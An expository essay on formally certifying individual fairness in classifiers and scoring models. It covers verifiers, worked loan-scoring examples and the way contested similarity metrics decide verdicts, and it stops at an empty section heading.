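# Certifying individual fairness and other properties that rest on contested values

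## What an individual fairness certificate says

An individual fairness certificate is a mathematical proof that a model never gives very different outcomes to two people who are similar for the task at hand. The models are classifiers and scoring rules, which take recorded features of a person, such as income or years in work, and return a category or a number. Lenders use them to assess credit, employers to sort applicants, and courts to estimate the risk of reoffending.

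Most checks for discrimination in such models compare averages between groups. For example, an auditor might check whether men and women get loans at the same rate, or whether the model makes the same share of mistakes about each. Researchers call these criteria group fairness. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outcomes. A certificate can cover every pair of people the model could score, including people who have never applied.

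The proof establishes one formal statement about the model, called the specification. Whoever writes the specification must decide who counts as similar to whom and how large a difference in outcome is too large. People disagree about both, so two parties can accept the same proof and still disagree about whether the model is fair.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the requirement its mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*. One of their examples was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to decide which cards to show. They thought group criteria too weak for such cases. A firm could meet a group criterion by interviewing a proportionate number of minority candidates while deliberately picking unqualified ones, and then use the poor results to justify future discrimination.

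Their alternative starts from a similarity metric, a function d that gives the distance between two people for a given task, where small means similar. The classifier M assigns to each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. A second distance, D, measures how far apart two such distributions are. The classifier is fair relative to d if, for every pair of people x and y,

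D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output may change as the input changes. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, one standard choice of D, the total variation distance, is the difference between two applicants' approval probabilities. If one applicant has an 80 per cent chance of approval and another 70 per cent, D is 0.1, and the condition holds for that pair only if the metric puts them at least 0.1 apart.

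A lender with a fixed cut-off always approves the person just above it and always refuses the person just below it, so D between them is 1, its maximum, however alike they are. A randomised classifier can instead let the chance of approval rise gradually.

Many bad classifiers satisfy the condition. For example, a bank that refuses everybody satisfies it under any metric, because D is then always zero. Dwork and colleagues therefore added a loss function, which gives the firm's loss for each possible outcome for each person, and looked for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that meet the condition. A fairness certificate covers only the condition, not how well the model predicts repayment.

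### Two thresholds and a loan scorer

Work on verification mostly uses a slightly different statement. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, replaced the sliding limit with two fixed thresholds, and Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, applied the same form to neural networks. Write f(x) for the model's numerical output. The model is fair if

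for all x, x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε, |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ δ.

Here ε is the largest distance at which two people count as similar, and δ is the largest difference in outcome allowed between them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) presents this threshold form as the usual practical relaxation of the Lipschitz condition. The Lipschitz condition requires nearly identical people to get nearly identical outcomes, whereas the threshold form lets their outcomes differ by as much as δ, the same limit it sets for people exactly ε apart. It sets no direct limit for a pair slightly further apart than ε, but if a third possible person is within ε of both, the pair's outcomes can differ by at most 2δ.

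A small example will serve from here on. A lender scores applicants with the formula

f = 0.2 + 0.5·income + 0.3·postcode index,

where both features run from 0 to 1, and reads the score as the probability of approval. The lender also records a protected attribute a, a feature such as race or sex that should not affect the decision, but leaves it out of the formula. Set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. For the metric, take the larger of the two feature differences, so that two applicants are similar when their incomes differ by at most 0.1 and their postcode indices do too.

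Between two similar applicants, the income term can change by at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the postcode term by at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the scores differ by at most 0.08. This is below the allowed 0.1, so the scorer passes. The bound is exact, because an applicant with income 0.3 and postcode index 0.5 scores 0.50 and one with income 0.4 and postcode index 0.6 scores 0.58. Benussi and colleagues call this worst gap δ_max. Certifying the scorer means showing that δ_max does not exceed δ.

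Some authors use the term individual fairness for a narrower requirement. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, require only that changing the protected attribute, with every other feature held fixed, never changes the prediction. This is the attribute-flip test. John and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own definition, in which the protected attribute can vary without limit and the threshold for every other feature is zero. The loan scorer passes because a is not in its formula. It would still pass if the postcode index tracked a closely, because the test cannot detect proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected one.

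### Pairs of people, near and far

A violation of individual fairness involves two similar people whose scores are too far apart, so a single score of 0.58 can't be called fair or unfair by itself. Computer scientists call such a property a hyperproperty because judging it requires comparing several runs of a program, whereas a plain safety property, such as "the output never exceeds 1", needs only one. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, take this as the starting point for their verifier. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) puts fairness and robustness in the same class when both must hold over the whole input space.

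Robustness is the property most similar to individual fairness, and most of the available tools come from robustness research. A robustness check usually starts from one known input, such as an image of a stop sign, and shows that no small disturbance changes the label. Applied to fairness, this gives a local guarantee that the model treats everyone similar to a given applicant much as it treats that applicant. A global guarantee covers every pair of similar people in the input domain, so both members of the pair are unknowns in the problem.

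The difference hardly shows for the loan scorer, because a linear formula responds to a change in income the same way everywhere. But suppose the lender subtracts 0.2 from the score of anyone whose income is below 0.1. A local check around an applicant with income 0.3 covers only incomes from 0.2 to 0.4, so the scorer still passes. Yet an applicant with income 0.05 and postcode index 0.5 is similar to one with income 0.15 and postcode index 0.6, and their scores are 0.28 apart.

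Real networks show large gaps of this kind. Khedr and Shoukry trained several networks on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records for predicting income, and checked each one locally, around the training data, and globally, across the whole input space. For the global check, they divided the input space into regions, one for each combination of categorical features such as occupation. One network passed every local check, but they could certify only 65.98 per cent of the regions. A second network, checked under a wider definition of similarity, scored 81.42 per cent locally and 6.40 per cent globally.

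A local guarantee can still be useful if its scope is clear. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) adjust a trained network until it provably gives the same decision throughout the neighbourhood of each person on a chosen list. They also report an average fairness improvement of 93.16 per cent over the entire input space, but this figure is measured, and the proof covers only the neighbourhoods.

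### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier is the procedure that produces or checks a certificate. John and colleagues describe two qualities one might want from it, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every model it reports as having no bias has none, as the specification defines bias. It is complete if it always finishes, either by correctly reporting no bias or by finding a genuine pair of people whom the model treats too differently.

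Soundness is what makes a certificate a proof. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and many verifiers do without it. They compute an upper bound on the worst gap and compare it with δ. A crude verifier that could establish only that the loan scorer's gap is at most 0.12 would be sound, since the true gap is 0.08, but it could not issue a certificate for δ = 0.1. Zhang and Sun therefore list three possible results: verified, falsified and undecided. A model without a certificate may still be fair by the chosen definition, and only a violating pair shows that it is not. For linear models like the loan scorer, John and colleagues have a method that is both sound and complete, though it can take a long time to run in the worst case.

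A sound verifier certifies a model only if the model satisfies the specification it was given. It checks the model against no other standard, so the certificate doesn't show whether that specification defines fairness well.

### What the proof takes as given

Before a verifier can start, someone has to choose the features, the input domain, the metric, ε, δ and the output to compare for the two people. In the loan example, each of these choices affects what the one-line proof establishes, but all of them are assumptions of the proof.

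The thresholds are the simplest case. The worst gap is 0.8 times ε, so the scorer passes with ε at 0.125 and fails at 0.13. With ε back at 0.1, it passes for any δ down to 0.08 and fails at 0.07. Arithmetic gives no reason to choose one of these numbers over another. John and colleagues leave the thresholds to knowledge of the particular field. Ma and colleagues suggest that an age difference of a few years may not matter. That sounds sensible for a mortgage but less so for a school place.

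The definition of similarity depends on how each feature is scaled. Suppose 1 on the income scale stands for £100,000, so that ε = 0.1 allows a difference of £10,000. If the lender had let 1 stand for £200,000 instead, the same lending rule would have an income weight of 1.0. Applicants £20,000 apart would count as similar, the worst gap would be 0.13, and the scorer would fail. The definition also depends on which features are included. Two applicants with the same income and postcode are at distance zero here, even if one has held a job for twenty years and the other for a month.

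Dwork and colleagues point out that one can evaluate a classifier against a notion of fairness that uses information the classifier never receives. In the loan example, the metric could use *a* even though the formula does not.

The input domain determines which pairs of people the certificate covers. Dwork and colleagues wrote their condition for a set of real individuals. Verifiers for neural networks usually use a range for each feature instead (Zhang and Sun give the example of weekly working hours between 1 and 100), which includes combinations that no living person has. This makes the certificate harder to obtain, and it can fail because of two people who could not exist. Narrowing the domain makes the certificate easier to obtain. The scorer with the deduction for low incomes fails over the full range but passes if the lender excludes incomes below 0.1, in which case the certificate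 does not cover the people the deduction hurts.

A certificate also depends on which output it covers. Suppose the lender stops treating the score as a probability and approves everyone who reaches 0.6. Two applicants with income 0.5 and postcode indices of 0.49 and 0.51 score 0.597 and 0.603, so only the second gets the loan, although they are just 0.02 apart. The certificate for the scores remains true, but the decisions cannot be certified. If every two similar people must get the same decision, and a chain of small steps connects any applicant to any other, then everyone must get the same decision. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) makes the same point about a simple form of global robustness. Categorical features can break the chain, since no small step leads from one occupation to another, and a certificate for decisions can then hold for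 a classifier that treats whole occupations differently.

The metric has the largest effect of all. In the loan example, it gives a tenth of the postcode scale the same weight as a tenth of the income scale, which is a substantive view about lending. Benussi and colleagues assume that a domain expert supplies the metric. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to continual revision.

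### Mistaken and contested specifications

Software engineers have long known that a proof is only as good as its specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several servers and had machine-checked proofs of correctness. In more than eight months, they found no faults in the protocols that the proofs covered, but they found 16 elsewhere. Eleven were in the thin layer of code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk, mostly because the developers had made false assumptions about networks, disks or memory. One server erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data.

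Two faults were in the specifications. Neither made the running servers misbehave, but each would have let faulty code pass. One was in an example program for sharing photos. Its check should have confirmed that anyone who could see the announcement of a new photo could also see the photo. It mistakenly tested the announcement a second time, so it could never fail. Nobody defended the error, and changing one name fixed it.

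In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues give an even plainer example. A programmer specifies a sorting routine by requiring that each number in the output be no larger than the next. A verifier will approve a routine that always returns an empty list, because the specification doesn't also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Goldweber and colleagues stress that no one can prove a specification correct, because it expresses what the developer intended, and intentions are not mathematical objects. But one can show the developer an example of behaviour that the specification permits. Using tools built on this idea, they found ten specification faults in six verified systems.

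The method works because the developer says at once that the empty list is wrong when shown it. It works less smoothly when the parties want different things. The other specification fault in the 2017 study concerned a server that was supposed to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had not understood exactly-once execution to be part of the correctness criterion, and added a comment to the code saying so. The dispute was manageable because both sides agreed on what the specification permitted, and an engineer who needed exactly-once execution could now see that the proof did not guarantee it.

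The same method can be applied to the loan scorer. Two applicants both have income 0.5, but their postcode indices are 0.2 and 0.9, and they score 0.51 and 0.72. The specification permits this because they are 0.7 apart on the postcode scale and so do not count as similar. Two officials disagree about whether the metric is wrong. One says that defaults are more common in the first neighbourhood and that a lender may take this into account. The other says that the neighbourhoods differ because of decades of segregation, that the postcode is standing in for a, and that the two applicants, who have the same income, are similar. Both officials understand the formula and the proof. Better data on defaults might narrow their disagreement, but would not settle whether a lender may lower someone's score because of their neighbours' records.

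A specification is value-laden when its content depends on moral or political judgments about which informed people disagree. The sorting routine's specification was mistaken because it failed to express a purpose that everyone shared. The metric in the loan example may express its author's purpose exactly, but people disagree about that purpose.

Fairness specifications can also contain ordinary mistakes, such as a programmer reading the wrong column into the metric. Hardly anyone would defend the extreme metrics for lending either. A metric that puts every two people at distance 1 lets any classifier pass, and one that puts everybody at distance 0 allows only classifiers that treat all applicants alike. There is no agreed test for the wide range of metrics between these extremes.

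Dwork and colleagues are ambivalent about whether there is a single right metric. They describe the metric as ideally expressing "ground truth", and they consider how many questions a panel of experts would have to answer to approximate "the right metric". That may be reasonable for some tasks, since cardiologists can probably agree, for most purposes, on which patients have similar hearts. But the paper also cites the economic literature on equality of opportunity for the point that philosophers differ mainly over which personal characteristics are irrelevant, and choosing a similarity metric means deciding nearly the same thing. In its discussion of affirmative action, one view is that a student's test results show how strong she is. Another is that they understate what she could do because she had less access to good schooling, and that the strongest students in a disadvantaged group are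 really similar to the strongest students elsewhere. These views yield different metrics, and a classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under one and violate it under the other. Experts who disagree about the student will therefore also disagree about whether a certificate shows that the classifier is fair.

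## How the proof is obtained and what has been proved

Once someone has chosen the features, the metric, ε and δ, a verifier has to compute δ_max, the largest gap in the model's output between any two similar people, or at least an upper bound on it. One line of arithmetic was enough for the loan scorer because its formula is linear, but neural networks are generally nonlinear.

A network passes the features through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function called the activation. A common activation, ReLU, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last neuron of a classifier often uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Because of the activations, the effect of extra income can depend on every other feature. Testing every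 pair of people is impossible because there are infinitely many possible pairs.

### Two copies of the network

Benussi and colleagues turn the search for δ_max into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and some of its variables can only be 0 or 1. They write out the network twice with the same weights, once for a person x' and once for a person x'', and treat the features of both people as variables. They then maximise |f(x') − f(x'')|. The network's weighted sums are already linear, but the activations and the metric still have to be put into linear form.

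Suppose the lender uses a single ReLU neuron to subtract 2·max(0, 0.1 − income) from the original score, so that the deduction grows gradually as income falls below 0.1. A 0/1 variable records whether the neuron is active, meaning that income is below 0.1. Once that variable is fixed, the score is linear again. Two applicants need two such variables, which makes four cases. If both incomes are above 0.1, the gap is at most 0.08, as before. The other three cases allow gaps of up to 0.28. For example, an applicant with income 0 and postcode index 0.5 scores 0.15, while one with income 0.1 and postcode index 0.6 scores 0.43.

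The sigmoid takes more work because it is curved everywhere. Benussi and colleagues first compute the lowest and highest values that can reach the neuron, then cut that range into pieces on which the curve bends only one way. Where it bends upwards, the straight line between the end points lies above the curve and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it; the reverse is true where it bends downwards. These lines form an upper and a lower boundary, and the program lets the neuron's output take any value between them. Further 0/1 variables select the piece. With 32 pieces, the largest error was about 0.00001.

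A robustness check can leave out the final sigmoid because the check depends only on the predicted class, which the sign of the sigmoid's input determines. A fairness check on scores has to include the sigmoid, because equal changes in its input can change the probability by different amounts. Moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, while moving it from 5 to 6 raises it by only 0.004.

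The metric comes last. If it is the largest feature difference, as in the loan example, it translates directly into one limit per feature. Benussi and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x', x'') = √((x' − x'')ᵀ S (x' − x'')),

which generalises ordinary straight-line distance. The matrix S determines how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. The people within ε of a given person fill an ellipsoid, which linear constraints cannot describe exactly. So the method rotates the axes to line up with the ellipsoid and puts a box around it, limiting the difference along each axis i to ε/√Λᵢ, where Λᵢ is the weight that S gives to that axis.

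The corners of the box contain pairs who are further apart than ε, so the method can fail to certify a model that meets the specification. For the original loan scorer with straight-line distance and ε = 0.1, the true worst gap is 0.1 × √(0.5² + 0.3²), or about 0.058. The box lets both features change by 0.1 at once, so the method returns 0.08. With δ = 0.07, the scorer meets the specification, but the method fails to certify it.

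### Why the bound is sound and the search is slow

All of these approximations can only raise the maximum. Any two similar people, together with their true scores, satisfy every constraint in the program, but so do some pairs who are not similar and some scores that the network would never produce. The program's maximum, which Benussi and colleagues call δ*, is therefore at least δ_max, so if δ* is at most δ, δ_max is too. If δ* exceeds δ, someone has to run the pair that attains it through the real network to find out whether the violation is genuine.

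The solver finds δ* using branch and bound. It starts by letting the 0/1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the answer. It then fixes one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, recomputes the limit in each, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. The solver has an upper limit at every stage, so a user can stop it early and still have a valid limit, though a looser one.

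The number of branches makes the method slow. A ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and two copies of the network have up to 4ⁿ, or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 64 neurons. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, but Benussi and colleagues give the worst-case time as exponential in the number of variables.

The experiments used four datasets: Adult, Credit (payment defaults), German (credit risk) and Crime (rates of violent crime). The networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. The solver stopped after 180 seconds, which was often enough for these small networks. The bounds rose with ε and tended to fall as the networks got deeper. At ε = 0.25 every network had a bound above 0.5, although none of them received the sensitive columns. On the Crime data, networks with up to two layers of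 2,048 neurons each still had informative bounds, but these were looser for the larger networks, probably because the solver ran out of time.

### "Orders of magnitude" fairer

Benussi and colleagues also used the solver during training. For each training record, the solver finds the similar person whose score differs most, which is easier than the full problem because one of the two people is already known. Training then penalises that gap along with the prediction error. They compared the resulting networks with networks trained in the ordinary way without the sensitive columns, and with networks trained by SenSR, an earlier method that uses gradients to search for similar people who are treated badly and gives no guarantee. Among networks with more than one hidden layer, the new method improved on ordinary training by an average factor of 78,598 and on SenSR by an average factor of 27,739.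 The paper therefore claims that its networks are "orders of magnitude fairer".

That claim concerns the certified gap under one Mahalanobis metric at ε = 0.2, and both SenSR and the new method had trained for that metric and that ε. A regulator who prefers another metric can't use it to decide which network is fairer. A few networks with bounds close to zero can also produce enormous ratios that inflate the averages. In one comparison that the paper gives in full, for a network with a single layer of 100 neurons on the Adult data, the bound fell from 0.042 to 0.00072, a factor of 58.

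The training took about three hours on average and nine hours for the 100-neuron network, while the other two methods took at most half a minute.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Benussi and colleagues found a slight improvement in balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the networks trained without the sensitive columns had the best ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Sun later tested the same training method on the Adult data and measured accuracy between 76.2 and 83.1 per cent, depending on the protected attribute, against 83.3 per cent for ordinary training. About 76 per cent of the people in that dataset belong to the lower income class, so a model that put everyone in that class would score about as well as the bottom of the range. When age was the protected attribute, changing it still altered the predicted class for about 7 per cent of the people tested, which is possible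 because even a small change in score can move someone across the cut-off.

### Searching for a counterexample

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) works with decisions instead of scores. Its basic specification is the attribute-flip test over the whole input domain. A relaxed version also lets selected other features differ slightly, and a targeted version covers only part of the population, such as people in sales jobs who work more than 50 hours a week.

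They use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. They give it two copies of the network, the limits on the inputs, and the condition that the two outputs fall in different classes, which is the negation of what they hope to prove. If all the conditions can be true at once, the solver returns a pair of people for whom the network violates the specification. Otherwise, no such pair exists and the network passes.

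Applied directly, the solver settled only one case out of 25, with 30 hours for each network. Fairify therefore divides the input domain into boxes, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, and simplifies the network separately for each box. Within a small box, many ReLU neurons can never become active. Interval arithmetic identifies some of them by calculating the largest total each neuron can receive, using the largest possible inputs for positive weights and the smallest for negative ones. If that total is not above zero, the neuron always outputs zero in this box and can be removed without changing the network's output there. The solver then checks the remaining neurons one at a time for others that can never become active.

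If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and look unimportant. Because this step is a guess, the smaller network may differ from the original. A certificate obtained this way therefore applies to the smaller network, and Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy that one instead.

One violation is a pair of records for an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. The records differ only in race, but the network puts them in different classes. This pair refutes the specification whether or not such a person exists.

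Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons, from earlier research and from Kaggle, a site where people share models and data, and gave the solver 30 minutes for each. They describe 19 of the networks as verified, meaning that the solver reached a verdict. Zhang and Sun report that the solver found violations in all 19, left the other 6 undecided and verified none as fair. When Biswas and Rajan ran those six again with more time and smaller boxes, the solver found that three more violated the specification.

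The lack of certificates partly reflects the half-hour time limit. One bad pair is enough to falsify a network, but certifying it requires an answer for every box. The Adult data had 16,000 boxes, and Fairify got through at most 741 of them for any network in the main run, so it could not have certified any of the twelve Adult networks in that time, however fair they were. The violations it found are real, so more time would not remove them.

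A verdict of falsified can also cover very different models. For two small networks on the German data, with sex as the protected attribute, the solver settled all 201 boxes. It found violations in 195 boxes for the network with 23 neurons and in two for the network with 24. Both networks fail the specification, but a bank choosing between them would want to know the difference. The share of certified regions, which Khedr and Shoukry reported for their networks in *CertiFair*, shows this difference better than the verdict does.

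### Building fairness in and repairing it later

Because trained networks are hard to certify, Zhang and Sun start with an untrained one, give it small random weights and run Fairify on it. Such a network barely responds to its inputs, so the proof is easy. Fairify certified one network for each of six datasets, taking between 2 and 38 minutes each, and for Adult the proof covered all 16,000 boxes. The networks had a total of 124 neurons across five hidden layers, and their accuracy ranged from 55.6 to 75.6 per cent.

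Training must then improve the network without making it depend on the protected attribute. Zhang and Sun borrow randomised response, a technique in which people answer a sensitive question falsely with a known probability. Each time the algorithm uses a record, it may swap the protected attribute for another value. They choose the swap probability so that, on average, the updates that would make the network sensitive to the attribute cancel out.

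The theorem covers only the expected result of one update, and its proof treats the network as linear over a small step. An actual update depends on random draws and will deviate from the expected one. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large deviation and note that larger samples reduce it, but the attribute-flip test has no tolerance, so a network fails if the class of even one person near the cut-off changes. Their final proposition nevertheless calls the trained network's fairness guaranteed. The theorem supports the weaker claim that training preserves fairness in expectation. To establish the guarantee, one would run a verifier on the final weights.

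Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of every person in the test data, for nine combinations of dataset and attribute, and the prediction never changed. Average accuracy was 80.2 per cent, against 80.8 for ordinary training, and on Adult the training took only 2 per cent longer. They also trained a network with about 8.4 million parameters, far larger than any network Fairify checked. However, a network that never receives the protected attribute, such as the loan scorer, automatically passes the test of changing it.

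Ma and colleagues repair networks that are already in use. Their method, ProF, published in May 2026, gives its local guarantee for 100 records from the training data. In the basic version, two people count as similar if they differ only in protected attributes. In a relaxed version for the Adult dataset, their weekly working hours may also differ by one hour.

ProF first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce more similar inputs to the last layer. It then solves a mixed-integer program for the smallest change to the last layer's weights that puts each group of similar people entirely on one side of the cut-off. The program has one 0/1 variable per record and none for neurons, so the number of combinations does not grow with the size of the network. A repair took 18 seconds on average. The networks came from earlier verification studies, including Fairify, and two have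 accuracies that match those of Fairify networks with 45 and 64 neurons.

Before repair, about 9 of the 100 records on average had a similar person who got a different decision. After repair none did, but accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. Among 100,000 random inputs, used to measure the improvement over the whole input space, the share with a violation fell from 4.79 to 0.33 per cent. The repaired networks still had violations in five of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, so those networks fail the attribute-flip test that Fairify applies.

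Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues also certify one person at a time with *NNV3*, a verification toolbox they described in September 2026. They take a region around a person's record and compute a set containing every output the network can produce there. If the whole set falls in one class, that person gets a certificate. They report the share of people who get one for two networks trained on the Adult data. In their first test, which they call counterfactual fairness, only the sensitive attribute changes. In the others, the remaining features may also change by up to ε.

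| Network | Measure | Attribute only | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 neurons in two layers | People certified | 89% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| | Seconds per person | 0.78 | 0.89 | 2.17 | 5.53 |
| 50 neurons in one layer | People certified | 87% | 86% | 71% | 27% |
| | Seconds per person | 0.72 | 2.64 | 21.75 | 98.70 |

Widening ε from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers the smaller network's score from 87 to 22 per cent, with no change to its weights. The uncertified people may include some whom the network treats unfairly by this definition and others for whom the method could not reach an answer, and the score does not distinguish between the two groups.

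### What faster solvers would change

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that mixed-integer programming solvers have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined. But if each extra ReLU neuron multiplies the combinations by four, a solver that is a million times faster can, in the worst case, handle only about ten more neurons in the same time. Ways of avoiding the combinations, such as Fairify's pruning or ProF's restriction to the last layer, may therefore matter more than solver speed.

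Better solvers and tighter encodings could decide the three Fairify networks that remain open, check the final weights of Zhang and Sun's networks, and replace loose bounds with exact ones. Each of these is a question about whether a given f meets a given statement, and it has a definite answer.

Benussi and colleagues bound the difference in scores between individuals who are similar under a learned metric, while Biswas and Rajan rule out changes of class when only a protected attribute changes. A network can pass either check and fail the other, and a faster solver is no reason to prefer one property over the other.

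## How the choice of similarity metric decides the verdict

A similarity metric determines which pairs of people a verifier compares. If the metric puts two applicants far apart, a model can treat them very differently and still be certified. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, therefore argues that the value of the guarantee depends on how faithfully the metric reflects society's understanding of who is similar for the task.

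Certification work mostly uses the attribute-flip test, weighted distances, the Mahalanobis distance and distances on a learned embedding. Anyone who adopts one of these makes a claim about which differences between people are irrelevant to the decision.

### Weights as claims about relevance

A weighted ℓp distance combines the differences between two people, feature by feature:

d(x', x'') = (Σᵢ θᵢ |xᵢ' − xᵢ''|ᵖ)^(1/p),

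where θᵢ is the weight on feature i. The ℓ∞ version, which the loan example has used so far, takes the largest weighted difference instead of a sum.

A large weight in the similarity metric lets a feature affect the model's decisions more, because even a small difference in that feature makes two people dissimilar, and the model may then treat them differently. If the weight is zero, two people stay similar however much they differ in that feature, so the model has to treat them nearly alike. Giving a feature zero weight therefore means claiming that it is irrelevant to the task. Benussi and colleagues give zero weight to sensitive features such as sex and race. Biswas and Rajan include a query for the Adult data that treats people as similar whatever their marital status.

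Someone who relies on the attribute-flip test alone claims that every recorded difference outside the protected attribute, however small, may justify different treatment.

The loan scorer is f = 0.2 + 0.5·income + 0.3·postcode index, with ε and δ both at 0.1 and zero weight on the protected attribute throughout.

The scorer has already passed under two metrics. Its largest gap is 0 under the attribute-flip test, and 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 under weighted ℓ∞ with weight 1 on both income and postcode.

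Suppose instead that the metric gives postcode a weight of 0, because whoever sets it regards postcode as a proxy. Incomes can still differ by at most 0.1, but postcode indices can now differ by as much as 1. The largest gap in scores is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so the scorer fails. For example, an applicant with income 0.3 and postcode index 0 scores 0.35, while one with income 0.4 and postcode index 1 scores 0.70.

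The model is the same each time, and all three proofs are correct. The verdict changes between the last two metrics, when the postcode weight drops below 0.6. At that weight, similar applicants can be a sixth of the postcode scale apart, which adds 0.05 to the gap and brings it to 0.1. I know of no argument about lending that favours a weight of 0.65 over 0.55.

The disagreement matters in practice because an address is a common input to loan models, according to *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020). The paper also describes an admissions system at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, built from the records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammatical mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. The system came to associate race, birthplace and address with a lower chance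 of acceptance, and continued to do so after the applicants' English had improved.

An official who thinks the postcode is a proxy would want the lender to cut the postcode's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05, the most that the zero-weight metric allows. But income may also carry information about the protected attribute. If the official gave income zero weight in the metric too, a scorer could pass only if no two applicants' scores differed by more than 0.1. Someone has to decide which correlated features remain legitimate, and causal models of fairness are one attempt to make that decision less arbitrary.

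### Combinations of features

Weighted distances treat each feature separately, but information about a protected attribute may be spread over several features. The Mahalanobis distance can account for this because its matrix S can weight combinations of features. Benussi and colleagues estimate from data which combinations of permitted features best predict the protected attribute, then choose S so that differences along those combinations don't count.

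Suppose that for the loan data this combination is 0.6·income + 0.8·postcode index. An applicant with income 0.2 and postcode index 0.1 is at distance zero from one with income 0.8 and postcode index 0.9, because they differ only along the discounted direction. They score 0.33 and 0.87. The largest score gap between any two applicants within ε = 0.1 of each other is about 0.74.

Using this metric means accepting that the part of income and postcode that correlates with group membership is irrelevant to lending, even if it also predicts repayment. Many people who would ignore postcode would object to treating incomes of £20,000 and £80,000 as equivalent.

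An embedding is a function, often a small neural network, that turns each person's features into a new list of numbers. The metric measures the distance between these lists. For example, an embedding could leave the postcode index unchanged and cap income at 0.6. All incomes above 0.6 would then count as equal, perhaps because income beyond that level makes no difference to a loan of this size. Incomes of 0.5 and 1.0 would be only 0.1 apart, and the scorer's largest gap would be 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28.

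Anyone can read that rule and dispute it, but this is much harder with a learned embedding. The one that Benussi and colleagues tried has ten neurons, and they acknowledge that embeddings are more flexible but less interpretable. Such a metric still treats some differences as irrelevant, but nobody may have stated which ones.

| Metric for the loan scorer | Differences that never make two applicants dissimilar | Largest gap at ε = 0.1 | Verdict at δ = 0.1 |
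|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-flip test | Protected attribute | 0 | Pass |
| Weighted ℓ∞, weights 1 and 1 | Protected attribute | 0.08 | Pass |
| Embedding with income capped at 0.6 | Protected attribute; income above 0.6 | 0.28 | Fail |
| Weighted ℓ∞, weight 0 on postcode | Protected attribute; postcode | 0.35 | Fail |
| Mahalanobis | Protected attribute; the part of income and postcode that predicts it | 0.74 | Fail |

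### Leaving out the protected column

A model trained without the protected attribute passes the attribute-flip test automatically, as the loan scorer did, because flipping the attribute leaves the model's inputs unchanged. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the test's definition of similarity reasonable and also concludes that such a model passes automatically.

A model that doesn't receive the protected attribute passes the attribute-flip test, whatever else it does. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another live in postcodes with an index above 0.5, and the lender approves exactly the people who live in those postcodes. It approves 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, but the rule passes with a gap of 0 because flipping the attribute changes no decision. A certificate for this test is therefore informative only about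 models that receive the attribute, such as the networks in which Fairify found violations.

Wider metrics are a harder test. Under them, Benussi and colleagues found bounds above 0.5 on the difference between two similar people's scores, at ε = 0.25, even for networks trained without the sensitive columns. If the scores actually differ by more than 0.5, the two people fall on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5. Their paper concludes that deleting sensitive columns is generally not enough for individual fairness.

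I think the conclusion is right, but these numbers support it less directly than it seems. They are upper bounds, so the true gaps may be smaller, and a large gap need not come from a proxy. The weighted ℓ∞ metric in these experiments gives all permitted features the same weight, so two similar people can differ a little in education, working hours and everything else at once. A network whose output changes sharply with education could have a large gap even if education carried no information about sex or race. The bounds under the Mahalanobis distance are more relevant to proxies, because that metric lets similar people differ freely in the combinations of features that predict the sensitive attribute.

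### The same forests under two definitions

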